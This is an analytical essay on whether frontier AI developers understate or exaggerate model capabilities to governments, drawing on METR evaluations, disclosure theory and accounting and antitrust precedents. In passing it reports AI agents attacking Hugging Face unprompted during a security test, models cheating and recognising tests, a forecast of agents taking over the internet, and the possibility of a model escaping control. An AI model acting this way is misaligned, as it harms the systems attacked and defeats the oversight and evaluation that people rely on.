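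Anthropic denies that it wants to shut out small firms. The Decoder reports that Clark called the original accusation "perplexing" and argued that simple national standards could protect small firms. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said rules should spare companies that are not at the frontier. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement defending the draft by Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs. Cimino wrote that federal policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's published proposals as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what the company wanted.

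Much of Cimino's statement answers the opposite complaint, that the bill was too weak. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) explains that the draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model only if it threatened harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that this arguably made a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was, and that Anthropic's business interests seemed to have won. Cimino confirmed that the draft had borrowed California's threshold, conceded that it was probably time to re-evaluate that threshold, and promised to revise the parts that override state law.

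Both complaints could be right, because a bill that covers small developers but rarely stops a large one is roughly what a firm intent on capture would write. Cimino's statement suggests a more ordinary explanation for the weak parts, that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass a safety bill unless it also limits regulation. Amodei has since moved toward the safety advocates. In his November essay, quoted at length in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies should stay liable for harm even when they comply.

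Proof of regulatory capture would not show that a company exaggerated, because a rule can burden small firms unfairly even if every warning behind it is accurate. Sacks has allowed that Anthropic may believe what it says. In March 2026, he suggested that it might have acted more from ideology than from a wish to shut out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy site that shares his view of the company.

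### Calls for a slower pace

In the autumn of 2026, the leading developers began asking for limits on their own work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. His two reasons were that AI had been speeding up the development of its successors since about the summer, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face during a security test, though nobody had told them to. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The four biggest developers had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of the essay's publication, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

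Leaders of AI companies went further on November 30. Amodei proposed that Congress require independent audits, place outside evaluators inside the companies, and make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. He also suggested giving the government the power to block training. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

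Like the displays of unreleased models, these calls are evidence against a general policy of understatement. It is harder to say whether they are exaggerated. Amodei's most alarming claim is that within six to twelve months, a group of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. Nobody can check this forecast before March 2027.

The calls also suit the companies that make them. Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A slowdown helps the leading company most, because it makes it harder for rivals to catch up, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed one. Companies also give up little by asking for a law if Congress doesn't pass it. Eleven weeks after the September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

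Anthropic has also taken more expensive steps. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Speaking out is also politically damaging, and a company that cared only about its standing with the government would have gone quiet. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and had come to see them as a liability.

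None of this proves that Amodei is sincere, but his sincerity matters less than both sides tend to assume. His warnings may be right and still help his company sell its products. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still thinks the heads of AI companies should not decide how fast the industry moves.

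## The case that the gaps have other causes

One view is that governments would be badly informed about AI models even if developers had no wish to manage what governments believe. Those who accuse developers of understating their models and those who accuse them of exaggerating both assume that developers do have this wish. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, comes closest to the first view. It lists developers' secrecy among the obstacles to good evidence, but it begins with gaps in the science. Researchers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do, or explain why it gives a particular answer. Legislatures also take years to pass laws about systems that improve every month.

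### Secrets kept from competitors

Much of a model's quality comes from knowing which methods work. A rival that learns this can skip the failed experiments that another developer paid for, so developers guard this knowledge closely.

In October 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers when a finding depended on something it couldn't show them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported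 the finding that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

Redaction had mattered much less earlier in the year, when METR studied the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from marked exceptions, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The difference probably comes from the subject. A competitor gains little from reading how another company's agents might misbehave, but a lot from reading how that company uses AI to build better AI.

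Competition better explains why a developer doesn't publish information than why it doesn't share that information with a regulator in confidence. Companies have some reason to doubt that officials will keep secrets. OpenAI's 2022 paper on the AI Act, for example, became public because a journalist requested it under freedom of information rules. But Anthropic showed METR the evidence before redacting it, so a developer can share confidential information with an outsider when it wants to.

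### Details that would help attackers

Officials and criminals both want to know which systems a model can break into. If a developer published the instructions and tools its model used to break into a popular browser, attackers could repeat the attack before the browser's maker fixed the flaw.

Test materials can be dangerous too. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, reports that EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked for a harder version of a well-known hacking test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws. Anyone who stole the finished test would have a set of working attacks. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that to build the test responsibly, the company would have to buy information about unpublished flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

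*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives a more general reason for secrecy. Tests for misuse are reassuring only if the testers are better than attackers at drawing out a model's dangerous abilities. Testers can get that advantage by using versions of the model without safety training, but they lose it if an attacker steals the weights.

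These are good reasons to hide how a model carries out an attack, but they rarely justify hiding that it can. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it also published a long description of the model, reporting a "striking leap" in its scores on many benchmarks. Attackers could learn from the description that such a model was possible, which may have encouraged some of them, but they couldn't learn how to reproduce the model's work.

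### Tests that can't find a model's limits

Even a developer that wants to tell a regulator everything may not know what its model can do. If the model passes a test, it can do the task, but if it fails, the testers may only have failed to draw out the ability. Barnett and Thiergart therefore argue that tests can put a lower bound on a model's capability but never an upper bound.

OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows in a test called CyberSecEval 2. A buffer overflow is a common flaw in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. When a research effort called Project Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 percent of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. An official who had read only the first result would have badly underestimated the model, although nobody had concealed anything.

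METR ran into a different limit with Claude Mythos Preview. METR gives each model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a human expert, usually by timing skilled contractors. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. In its usual form, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

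where p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a human t hours, β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the model's "time horizon". At t = h the formula gives one half, so the horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, and usually finishes much faster than a person would.

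To estimate h with any precision, METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. If the model can do most of the longest tasks, the halfway point lies beyond the data and METR has to extrapolate. This happened with an early version of Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026. METR estimated h at 16 hours or more, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. When METR added the model to its public chart on May 8, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

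The top of that interval is more than six times the bottom. The estimate was also for a weaker model than the one that mattered most. Epoch AI notes that the version Anthropic gave its Project Glasswing partners in April was much stronger.

METR has since raised the ceiling with a November update that added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, Newsroom America reports. But the length of tasks the best models can complete had been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a 16-hour horizon becomes 128 hours within a year, so testers have to keep writing much longer tasks and finding people to time on them. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says the capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

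Errors in these measurements can make models look either stronger or weaker than they are. In January, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but stressed that the interval was wide, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for uncertainty about the human times might cut the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, with a range of zero to 60 percent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, found that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis. Officials can therefore be more confident about how fast models are improving than about how capable any one of them is.

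Testers are also short of time. METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, but some testers told Axios that companies now give them days to study a model before release, instead of the weeks they used to get. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says models are also making testing harder by cheating more and learning to recognize tests.

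Better science wouldn't fix all of this, because developers choose the release dates and usage limits. Chan pointed out that companies give testers access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side", and blamed the short testing periods and limited access on that dependence. Developers could give testers another fortnight, but a company that delays a release may lose customers to a less cautious rival, as Bengio and colleagues note. Outsiders can't tell from a low score whether a developer arranged weak tests on purpose, because that depends on what its staff knew.

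### What governments choose not to know

Governments create some of the gaps themselves. For example, laws that rely on training compute can miss improvements that come from giving a finished model more computing power each time it answers a question.

Governments can also keep information from each other. In July 2026, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* that the White House had begun to decide which companies and agencies could use the newest American models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied to CNBC that the White House approved companies' releases.

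In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report that a British official confirmed to Bloomberg. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed US official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the Politico report came two days after the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

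Anthropic appeared to be complying with the request. It had kept another model, Mythos 5.1, from the British institute and had said publicly that only some American organizations could use it. On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, allowing developers to give Britain early access again. Neither the White House nor the companies had confirmed this when Reuters asked, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

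The episode shows that one government can be well informed about a model while another isn't. If American officials tested a new model that month, they knew things about it that British officials did not, even though both dealt with the same company. So anyone who says that "governments" don't know what a model can do should specify which ones.

Anthropic hadn't understated Mythos 5.1 to Britain either. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that his staff lacked access to the model. They knew it existed and that they hadn't tested it, so they had no estimate of its capability, rather than one that was too low.

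### When a secret serves two purposes

Each of these causes is real, but none rules out a strategic motive. A company can want to keep information from its rivals and also be glad that regulators don't have it.

Anthropic's redactions are a good example because rivals and regulators would value the evidence for the same reason. Congress would want to know how much AI already speeds up research at these companies, and how, before deciding whether to adopt the waiting period between models that Amodei proposed in November. METR studied that question, and Anthropic withheld most of the best evidence from the public. Anthropic was probably not trying to avoid the rule, since its chief executive had asked for it. But a company that opposed the rule could redact the same pages and give the same explanation, and legislators would learn just as little.

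Motives should become easier to tell apart over time. If a developer is worried only about competitors, it should be willing to show a regulator the evidence in confidence and to publish it once competitors have caught up. If it is worried about attackers, it should release the details after the flaws have been fixed. A developer that admits something is missing also has a stronger claim to innocence than one that leaves a regulator unaware that a test took place. METR's readers, for example, knew that Anthropic had removed evidence and could allow for that.

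### Where the three views part

Much of the evidence so far is compatible with all three views. They disagree more clearly on five points:

- Which way do incentives pull? A developer that fears rules more than it needs investors should want to look weak, and one that needs investors more should want to look strong. On the third view, either pull has less effect on what governments know than secrecy and poor tests do.
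- Did earlier technology firms play down their power, and did they gain by it? If they did, AI developers have an example to follow. If governments regulated those firms just as quickly anyway, there was little to copy.
- When firms warned about rivals, were the warnings true? A firm that names a real competitor may be giving the regulator useful information, even if it also benefits.
- Did developers know more than they told governments? Internal records could help to settle this. They should show higher capability than the company reported if it understated, and lower capability than it advertised if it exaggerated. If measurement was the problem, they should show staff who were as unsure as the officials.
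- Did rules come later as a result? A firm may have misled a legislature that would have taken just as long if it had known the truth.

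## What a firm gains and loses by looking small

Much of the evidence on whether firms try to look small comes from accounting. Listed companies publish their profits every year, so researchers can compare what a company reported while the government was investigating it with what it reported in other years. Profits matter because politicians and regulators may take high profits as a sign that a company overcharges customers or has too little competition.

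Watts and Zimmerman (1978) proposed the political cost hypothesis in *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards*. It holds that large, visible firms prefer accounting that lowers their reported profit, because they then lose less to taxes, rules, lawsuits or a break-up. They tested it on letters that companies had sent to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, about a proposal to adjust accounts for inflation. They predicted that large firms whose reported profits would fall would support the proposal, and that other firms would oppose it if the extra bookkeeping cost enough to justify lobbying. The letters fitted the prediction.

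The result is suggestive because it is odd for a company to ask for a rule that makes it look less profitable. But large firms differ from small ones in many ways besides visibility, so later researchers looked for companies that faced a specific threat from the government.

### Moving profit between years

A company's profit differs from the cash it takes in, because accountants try to record sales and costs in the period they belong to. The adjustments are called accruals, and many of them depend on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Discretionary accruals are the part of reported profit that managers can shift from one year to another by changing these estimates.

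Suppose a company called Corvane earns $100 million a year before it allows for unpaid bills. Its records support an allowance of $10 million a year, which would leave a profit of $90 million in each of two years. In the first year, the government investigates Corvane for monopoly, and its managers set aside $30 million instead, reducing reported profit to $70 million. The next year, most of the customers pay, so the managers return the extra $20 million to profit and report $110 million. The two-year total is $180 million either way, but Corvane looks less profitable during the investigation. Its discretionary accruals are minus $20 million in the first year and plus $20 million in the second.

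Researchers can't see which estimates were honest, so they predict what a company's accruals should have been and treat the remainder as discretionary. A common version of the prediction is

accruals = a + b₁ × (change in revenue) + b₂ × (property, plant and equipment) + remainder,

with every quantity divided by the company's total assets. Growing revenue brings more unpaid invoices, and factories and equipment bring depreciation, so both should affect accruals in any year. The researcher estimates a, b₁ and b₂ from years without an investigation and applies them to the year with one. If the formula predicts accruals of minus 4 percent of assets and the company reports minus 6 percent, the discretionary part is minus 2 percent.

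The remainder also contains everything the formula leaves out. It is least reliable for companies having an unusually good or bad year. This is a problem because companies facing monopoly suits have often done very well, and companies asking for protection from imports have often done badly.

### Companies under investigation

Jones (1991), in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, studied American companies in industries that had asked for protection from imports. The US International Trade Commission investigates whether imports have injured such an industry, so the companies gain by looking weak. A firm may gain in a similar way by telling a regulator that it can't meet a proposed standard. Jones estimated each company's normal accruals from its history. In the year the Commission completed its investigation, accruals lowered profits by more than estimated.

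Dominant firms have more in common with the companies in Cahan's *The Effect of Antitrust Investigations on Discretionary Accruals* (1992). The two American antitrust agencies had argued in court that "excessive" accounting returns showed monopoly power, so a firm under investigation had a direct reason to report lower returns. Cahan studied 48 firms investigated for monopoly-related offenses over 15 years. After controlling for each firm's usual level of accruals and for conditions in each year, Cahan found that accruals were significantly lower in the years of investigation. Accruals didn't change in a matched group of firms that weren't investigated.

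The matched group makes it unlikely that the wider economy caused the drop. The investigation's own costs may still have caused it, since a company that may have to pay damages has an honest reason to set money aside.

Makar and Alam (1998), in *Earnings Management and Antitrust Investigations*, found that firms under investigation over mergers lowered their reported profits through discretionary accruals during economic expansions but not during recessions. Honest caution about legal costs explains this pattern less well than a motive to hide high profits. Firms still face legal costs in a recession, but their profits have often already fallen, which leaves them less to hide.

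A later paper by the same researchers, Makar and Alam's *The Valuation Of Discretionary Accruals And Antitrust Merger Investigations*, complicates this. It covers 123 mining and manufacturing firms that the agencies investigated over mergers between 1973 and 1992. Of these, 71 settled, and more than 83 percent of the settlers agreed to sell off assets. In the year after the case's initial outcome, the settlers' discretionary accruals averaged minus 1.5 percent of total assets, but the median was only minus 0.2 percent. A few firms with large adjustments account for much of the average, and the typical firm made almost no adjustment.

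Makar and Alam also found that these accruals helped predict the firms' later profits and that share prices reflected them. They think managers were using the accruals to share private information about the costs of antitrust action. If so, some of the lower profits accurately forecast trouble. Corvane's adjustment, by contrast, would have been misleading as a forecast, because the company's profit rose the following year.

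The effect also appears outside the United States. *Does European Union policy making explain accounting choices* reports that companies under investigation by the European Commission's competition department, which can impose very large fines, also used accruals that lowered their profits. Findings about political uncertainty in general are less consistent. *Does firm-level political risk influence earnings management?*, by Gupta, Kushwaha and colleagues, describes the earlier literature as mixed but finds that firms with more political risk manage their earnings more. Managing earnings can mean raising or lowering them, so this result alone doesn't show that these firms try to look poor.

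### Microsoft and IBM

No published study seems to have run these tests on today's largest technology companies. The closest evidence is an enforcement case against Microsoft. The Justice Department repeatedly pursued Microsoft over its hold on personal computer software during the company's fiscal years 1995 to 1998. In those years, Microsoft kept between about $200 million and $900 million in reserves that it had not disclosed and could not support with evidence, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Microsoft Corporation* (2002). Its reserves for obsolete inventory were so large that in June 1997 its entire inventory had a negative value on its books.

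This looks like Corvane on a larger scale, but the SEC's findings don't clearly support the political cost hypothesis. The SEC found that Microsoft had sometimes understated its income and sometimes overstated it, and cited no antitrust motive in its order. According to CNN/Money (2002), the inquiry was about whether Microsoft had delayed recording revenue to avoid disappointing Wall Street analysts in weaker periods. One of the reserves fits that account much better. Microsoft built up an allowance for marketing costs during the first three quarters of each year and released it into income at the end, which would have done little to hide the year's profit from the government. The company settled without admitting or denying the findings, and announced that it would pay no penalty and would not have to restate its results (Microsoft, 2002).

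A company can publish an invention instead of patenting it, which stops anyone else from patenting it but also gives up the exclusive right to use it. In *Defensive Disclosure under Antitrust Enforcement*, Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings examined IBM's patents and publications and found that the company published more inventions this way, including good ones, when antitrust enforcement was stronger. IBM earned less from its research by publishing than by patenting, so it gave up some income to look less like a monopolist. They extended the analysis to AT&T and Xerox.

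IBM actually gave up exclusive rights and became more open about its technology in the process, so this was not understatement. A firm that fears antitrust action may want to hide its influence but have no reason to hide its capability.

### Shareholders pull the other way

Microsoft's analysts point to a weakness in the political cost hypothesis. A company reports the same profit to everyone, and its shareholders want it to be high.

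Trade cases show the conflict most clearly. A foreign company is "dumping" when it sells goods abroad at unfairly low prices. European firms that complain of dumping can win a protective tariff if they show it has injured them. Godsell, Welker and Zhang (2017), in *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe*, found that the complaining firms lowered their reported earnings around the start of an investigation, but did so less when they were raising money by issuing shares or borrowing.

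In QSB Insight's *Telling a Tale for a Tariff*, Michael Welker gave more detail about the preliminary results. Officials judge injury by comparing an industry's recent profits with its profits before the dumping began. Firms' accounting raised reported profits by about 1 percent of assets in the earlier period and lowered them by about 1 percent in the later one. For a firm with $1 billion in assets, that is a $20 million decline that its business doesn't explain. The effect was stronger in private firms than in listed ones, whose managers have a share price to protect.

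Two further findings make it hard to attribute all this to honest accounting. The EU sets the tariff at the amount by which the foreign firm undercuts prices or the amount needed to undo the injury, whichever is smaller, and firms can often guess which it will be. The adjustments were concentrated in cases where the injury would decide the tariff. When officials review five years later whether the tariff is helping, firms want to show a recovery, and QSB Insight quotes Welker as saying that in these reviews "earnings are managed up". Firms thus adjusted their profits in whichever direction helped them, though they were dealing with the same kind of official both times.

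Godsell and colleagues also found smaller adjustments when more firms had joined a complaint. A tariff protects everyone in the industry, so each firm would rather let the others look poor. Only a handful of firms develop frontier AI, so each has more reason than a firm in a crowded industry to think its own figures will affect the rules.

However, companies sometimes seem to keep good news from shareholders to avoid alerting regulators. A listed company that buys a competitor would normally want its investors to know, since the share price should rise at once, but antitrust officials read the same announcements. Barrios and Wollmann (2022), in *A New Era of Midnight Mergers*, measured this effect using a rule that American listed companies must promptly report any acquisition worth at least 10 percent of their own assets. Deals just above and just below that threshold should be alike in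 most other ways. At the threshold, the share of deals with such reports rose by 34 percent, and the share in which a company bought a firm in its own industry fell by 11 percent. Barrios and Wollmann infer that companies avoided deals with competitors when they would have had to announce them. The share of same-industry deals didn't fall in this way among larger deals, which companies have to report to the government in advance anyway.

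Barrios and Wollmann estimate that public companies made $2.3 trillion worth of mergers between 2002 and 2016 without disclosing them individually. Most of the companies did not have to disclose them, because the law exempted smaller deals. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission ordered the five largest American technology companies to list a decade of acquisitions, and they listed hundreds that they had never reported to it.

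### AI developers between investors and regulators

A frontier developer needs far more capital than most of the firms in these studies, so it should have a stronger incentive to look capable to investors. If AI developers behave like the firms in trade cases, they should play down their models least when they are raising money, and listed developers should do it less than private ones.

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A 1 percent fall in its share price would cost its owners about $17.5 billion, while the highest penalty under California's law is $1 million per violation. A developer of that size would be foolish to talk down its models to avoid duties like California's if investors heard and believed the claims.

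Some rules would harm a developer much more. The waiting period Amodei proposed between models could make a developer lose its lead, and a government power to block training could prevent it from building a whole generation of models. A developer should therefore have little incentive to look weak when a legislature is considering a law about publishing safety documents, but a strong incentive when the law might stop a training run.

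Listing also makes it harder to tell investors and officials different things. A private company can brief a few investors in confidence, but a listed one has to publish its accounts and main risks, and investors may sue it if it misleads them. An official who receives a modest description of a model can compare it with what the company told its shareholders the same month. The mergers that companies hid from investors were mostly small relative to the companies, whereas an AI developer may have little to sell besides the capability of its best model.

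Still, investors don't need to hear about every capability. They care whether a model can write software or run a company's accounts, but few customers will pay for help with making a pathogen, so a developer loses little with investors by not mentioning that ability. Hacking ability lies in between, because defenders will pay for a model that finds security flaws, but attackers can use it too. If developers understate anything, it is probably the dangerous capabilities that few customers want. Accidents may be a more serious problem, because a report that a model escaped its developer's control could bring new rules and lower the share price, so neither regulators nor investors give the company a reason to volunteer it.

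By this reasoning, Anthropic's announcement about Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability is better evidence of candor than a mathematical proof, although Anthropic also had customers for that ability.

### Issues that few people follow

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper gives a different reason why a firm might want to avoid attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he argued that business usually wins on issues that voters don't follow. Politicians gain few votes by mastering such an issue, so they leave it to officials and working groups, where company managers know the most about it. When voters begin to care, politicians have a reason to overrule the managers, whose expertise then counts for less.

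Culpepper's main cases were the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters followed these, and the managers of large companies generally got the rules they wanted. Business had more difficulty with executive pay, which angered voters.

The political cost hypothesis is about how visible a firm is, while Culpepper writes about the visibility of issues. A company can benefit from an issue getting little public attention without understating anything. It may describe its products accurately to officials and still get the rule it wants because nobody else argued against it. But a firm that wants to keep an issue out of public view will avoid alarming people, which may mean saying little about what its newest system can do.

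OpenAI's dealings with the EU fit the argument fairly well. It sent officials its paper two months before ChatGPT came out, when few people outside the field were interested in general-purpose models. The final law, which set duties for providers of all such models, came after ChatGPT had made them famous. One law can't prove the argument, and by then legislators also had more capable models to worry about.

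The AI companies' public calls for a slower pace draw attention to AI regulation, but many of its details still go largely unnoticed. Millions of people have an opinion on whether AI is dangerous, but hardly any have one on whether "deploy" in a federal bill should include use inside the company. By Culpepper's reasoning, developers' influence should be greatest over definitions like that one, which also determine which models a regulator hears about.

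### Why silence ought to give a firm away

A firm may not be able to make regulators believe what it would like them to, because they know that firms have these motives and can draw conclusions from what firms leave out.

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that silence may not help sellers who want buyers to believe that a product is good. A developer that wants to look weak faces the same problem in reverse.

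Suppose a regulator knows that every developer has tested its newest model for a dangerous capability and has a score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely. Developers can keep their scores secret but can't falsify them. If all of them stay silent, the regulator will assume the average, 50. A developer with a score of 20 will then publish, because 20 looks safer than 50, and so will everyone else below 50. The regulator now knows that those still silent are between 50 and 100, and assumes they average 75. This gives a developer at 60 a reason to publish too. The next estimate is 87.5, and the process continues until only a developer with the maximum score has nothing to gain by publishing.

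Economists call this unraveling. It implies that a regulator needn't force anyone to disclose results, provided it knows the results exist and assumes the worst of those who hide them. The argument also requires that disclosure have no downside for the firm. For AI developers it often does, since a competitor or an attacker may learn something useful from a score.

### When the firm may have no result

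In 1985 Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, showed that unraveling stops if the firm may have nothing to disclose. A silent firm might be hiding a bad result or might have no result at all, and the regulator can't tell which. A firm with no result can't easily prove that.

This illustration adapts Dye's model to a developer that wants to look weak. Capability is again uniformly distributed from 0 to 100. Each developer has no result with probability q, regardless of its model's capability. Those with a result either publish it truthfully or stay silent, and the regulator estimates each silent developer's capability as the average for the silent group.

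Developers with low scores will publish and those with high scores will hide among the untested. Let c be the score at which a developer doesn't mind either way, and write s for c/100. The silent group then has two parts. Untested developers are a share q of all developers and have an average capability of 50. Developers hiding a score above c are a share (1 − q)(1 − s) and have an average of 50(1 + s). The regulator's estimate for the whole group is

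[50q + 50(1 − q)(1 − s)(1 + s)] / [q + (1 − q)(1 − s)].

A developer exactly at the cut-off looks the same whether it publishes or not, so this estimate must equal c, which is 100s. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

(1 − q)s² − 2s + 1 = 0.

The only solution between 0 and 1 is s = 1/(1 + √q), so the cut-off is c = 100/(1 + √q).

For q = 0.25, the square root is 0.5 and the cut-off is about 67. We can check this with 400 developers. A hundred have no result, and their average capability is 50. Of the 300 with results, a third score above 67, and these 100 average about 83. Together, these two groups make up the 200 silent developers, whose average is about 67, the estimate we started from.

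| Probability of no result (q) | Developers stay silent above | Share of developers with a result who hide it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | none |
| 0.01 | 91 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 67 | 33% |
| 0.50 | 59 | 41% |

Even a 1 percent chance of having no result lets a developer with a score of 95 look like one with 91. At q = 0.25 the same developer passes for 67, an underestimate of 28 points. The regulator in this example knows exactly how developers behave, and its estimate for the silent group is right on average. But it can't tell which silent developers have dangerous models, and it thinks worse of the honest untested developers than they deserve.

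For AI models, q is probably well above zero because the tests are immature and rushed. A developer that says it has no reliable result may well be telling the truth, which makes the same claim more believable from a developer that does have one.

The model also assumes that every developer wants to look weak. If developers cared only about impressing investors, at q = 0.25 they would instead publish scores above 33 and hide those below. An official who doesn't know which audience a developer has in mind can't be sure whether it is withholding a score because the score is high or because it is low.

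### When it pays not to test

Dye's model takes it as given that some firms have no result. A developer can also choose not to have one.

In the example as it stands, skipping the test would be a mistake. An untested developer is certain to get an estimate of 67. One that tests in secret can publish a low score and hide a high one, so its estimate will be 67 at worst and about 44 on average.

Developers aren't entirely free to hide a result. An employee may reveal it, a court may demand it, and California's law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose instead that a law requires developers to report any result they have but doesn't require them to test, and that earlier models have given each developer a good idea of what the test would show. A quarter of them are unable to test, for innocent reasons. The arithmetic is the same as before, except that developers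 that expect to score above 67 now skip the test instead of hiding the score. A developer that expects to score 95 is still taken for a 67, and it has no result for an investigator to find.

OpenAI warned EU officials of much the same incentive in its 2022 paper. Finding out how far developers have actually avoided tests requires examining their records, not just their incentives.

If a law requires every developer to run a particular test, none can claim to have no result, and withholding the score becomes suspicious again. But the theory assumes that a published score accurately measures the model's capability. A developer can still put little effort into elicitation and publish a score of 40 for a model that could reach 90.

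## How dominant technology firms described their own size

A technology company may have an incentive to look small without trying to. What it wrote to its staff and what it told officials are better evidence of whether it tried. The American antitrust case over Google's search engine, in which the two sides exchanged millions of pages, produced a large collection of both.

### Google's rules for writing

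Google gave its employees a page of advice on how to write about the company. The Justice Department used it as an exhibit in the search case and released a copy from August 2019, Google's *Five Rules of Thumb For Written Communications* (2019). Two of the five rules concern size. Staff should not "assume we control or dominate any market" or "try and define a market or estimate our market share". They should also assume that regulators will see everything they write, including e-mail. The department used an almost identical text, Google's *Five Rules of Thumb*, in its case over advertising technology.

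Google suggested safer words to its employees, according to company training slides that The Markup obtained and reported on in *To Head Off Regulators, Google Makes Certain Words Taboo* (2020). Employees could replace "market" with "industry" or "space", and "barriers to entry" with "challenges". Instead of "network effects", which make a service more useful as more people join it, they could write "valuable to users". In sales pitches, they were to use the approved phrase "User Preference for Google Search" and never "market share".

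Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, warned staff in a 2003 memo to avoid sounding like monopolists, and suggested in 2009 that they write "query share" instead of "market share", according to PYMNTS's *Google Allegedly Encourages Employees to Avoid Potentially Damaging Language, US Government Claims*. Bloomberg's *Googlers Told to Avoid Words Like ‘Share’ and ‘Bundle,’ US Says* (2023) reported that the government found the memo for the Google search trial.

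Google replied that these were "completely standard competition law compliance trainings", which it had given for well over a decade. Two antitrust lawyers with no reason to protect Google told The Markup much the same. Gary Reback has represented competitors in cases against the company, and Doug Melamed helped prosecute Microsoft for the Justice Department. Melamed thought such training was "not just trying to hide the truth" but also an attempt to avoid inflammatory language. A salesperson who boasts of owning a market has probably never thought about how an economist would define one, and a court may take the boast too seriously. Google similarly told staff that defining a market is tricky and that guesses about market share aren't reliable.

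Google's advice to staff about the word "market" is easier to defend than its advice about "network effect" and "scale effect", which it said carry an economic meaning that "doesn't really apply to what we do". Judge Amit Mehta, who decided the search case in August 2024, found that Google uses the data from its billions of searches to improve its results, which is a scale effect, and that its contracts had deprived rivals of scale.

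The rules could hardly hide Google's share of searches, because outsiders can estimate it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) puts that share at 80 percent of American searches in 2009 and nearly 90 percent in 2020, when Microsoft's Bing had about 6 percent. But the rules could remove evidence of how Google's managers saw their rivals and why they made their decisions, which regulators find much harder to get from anyone else.

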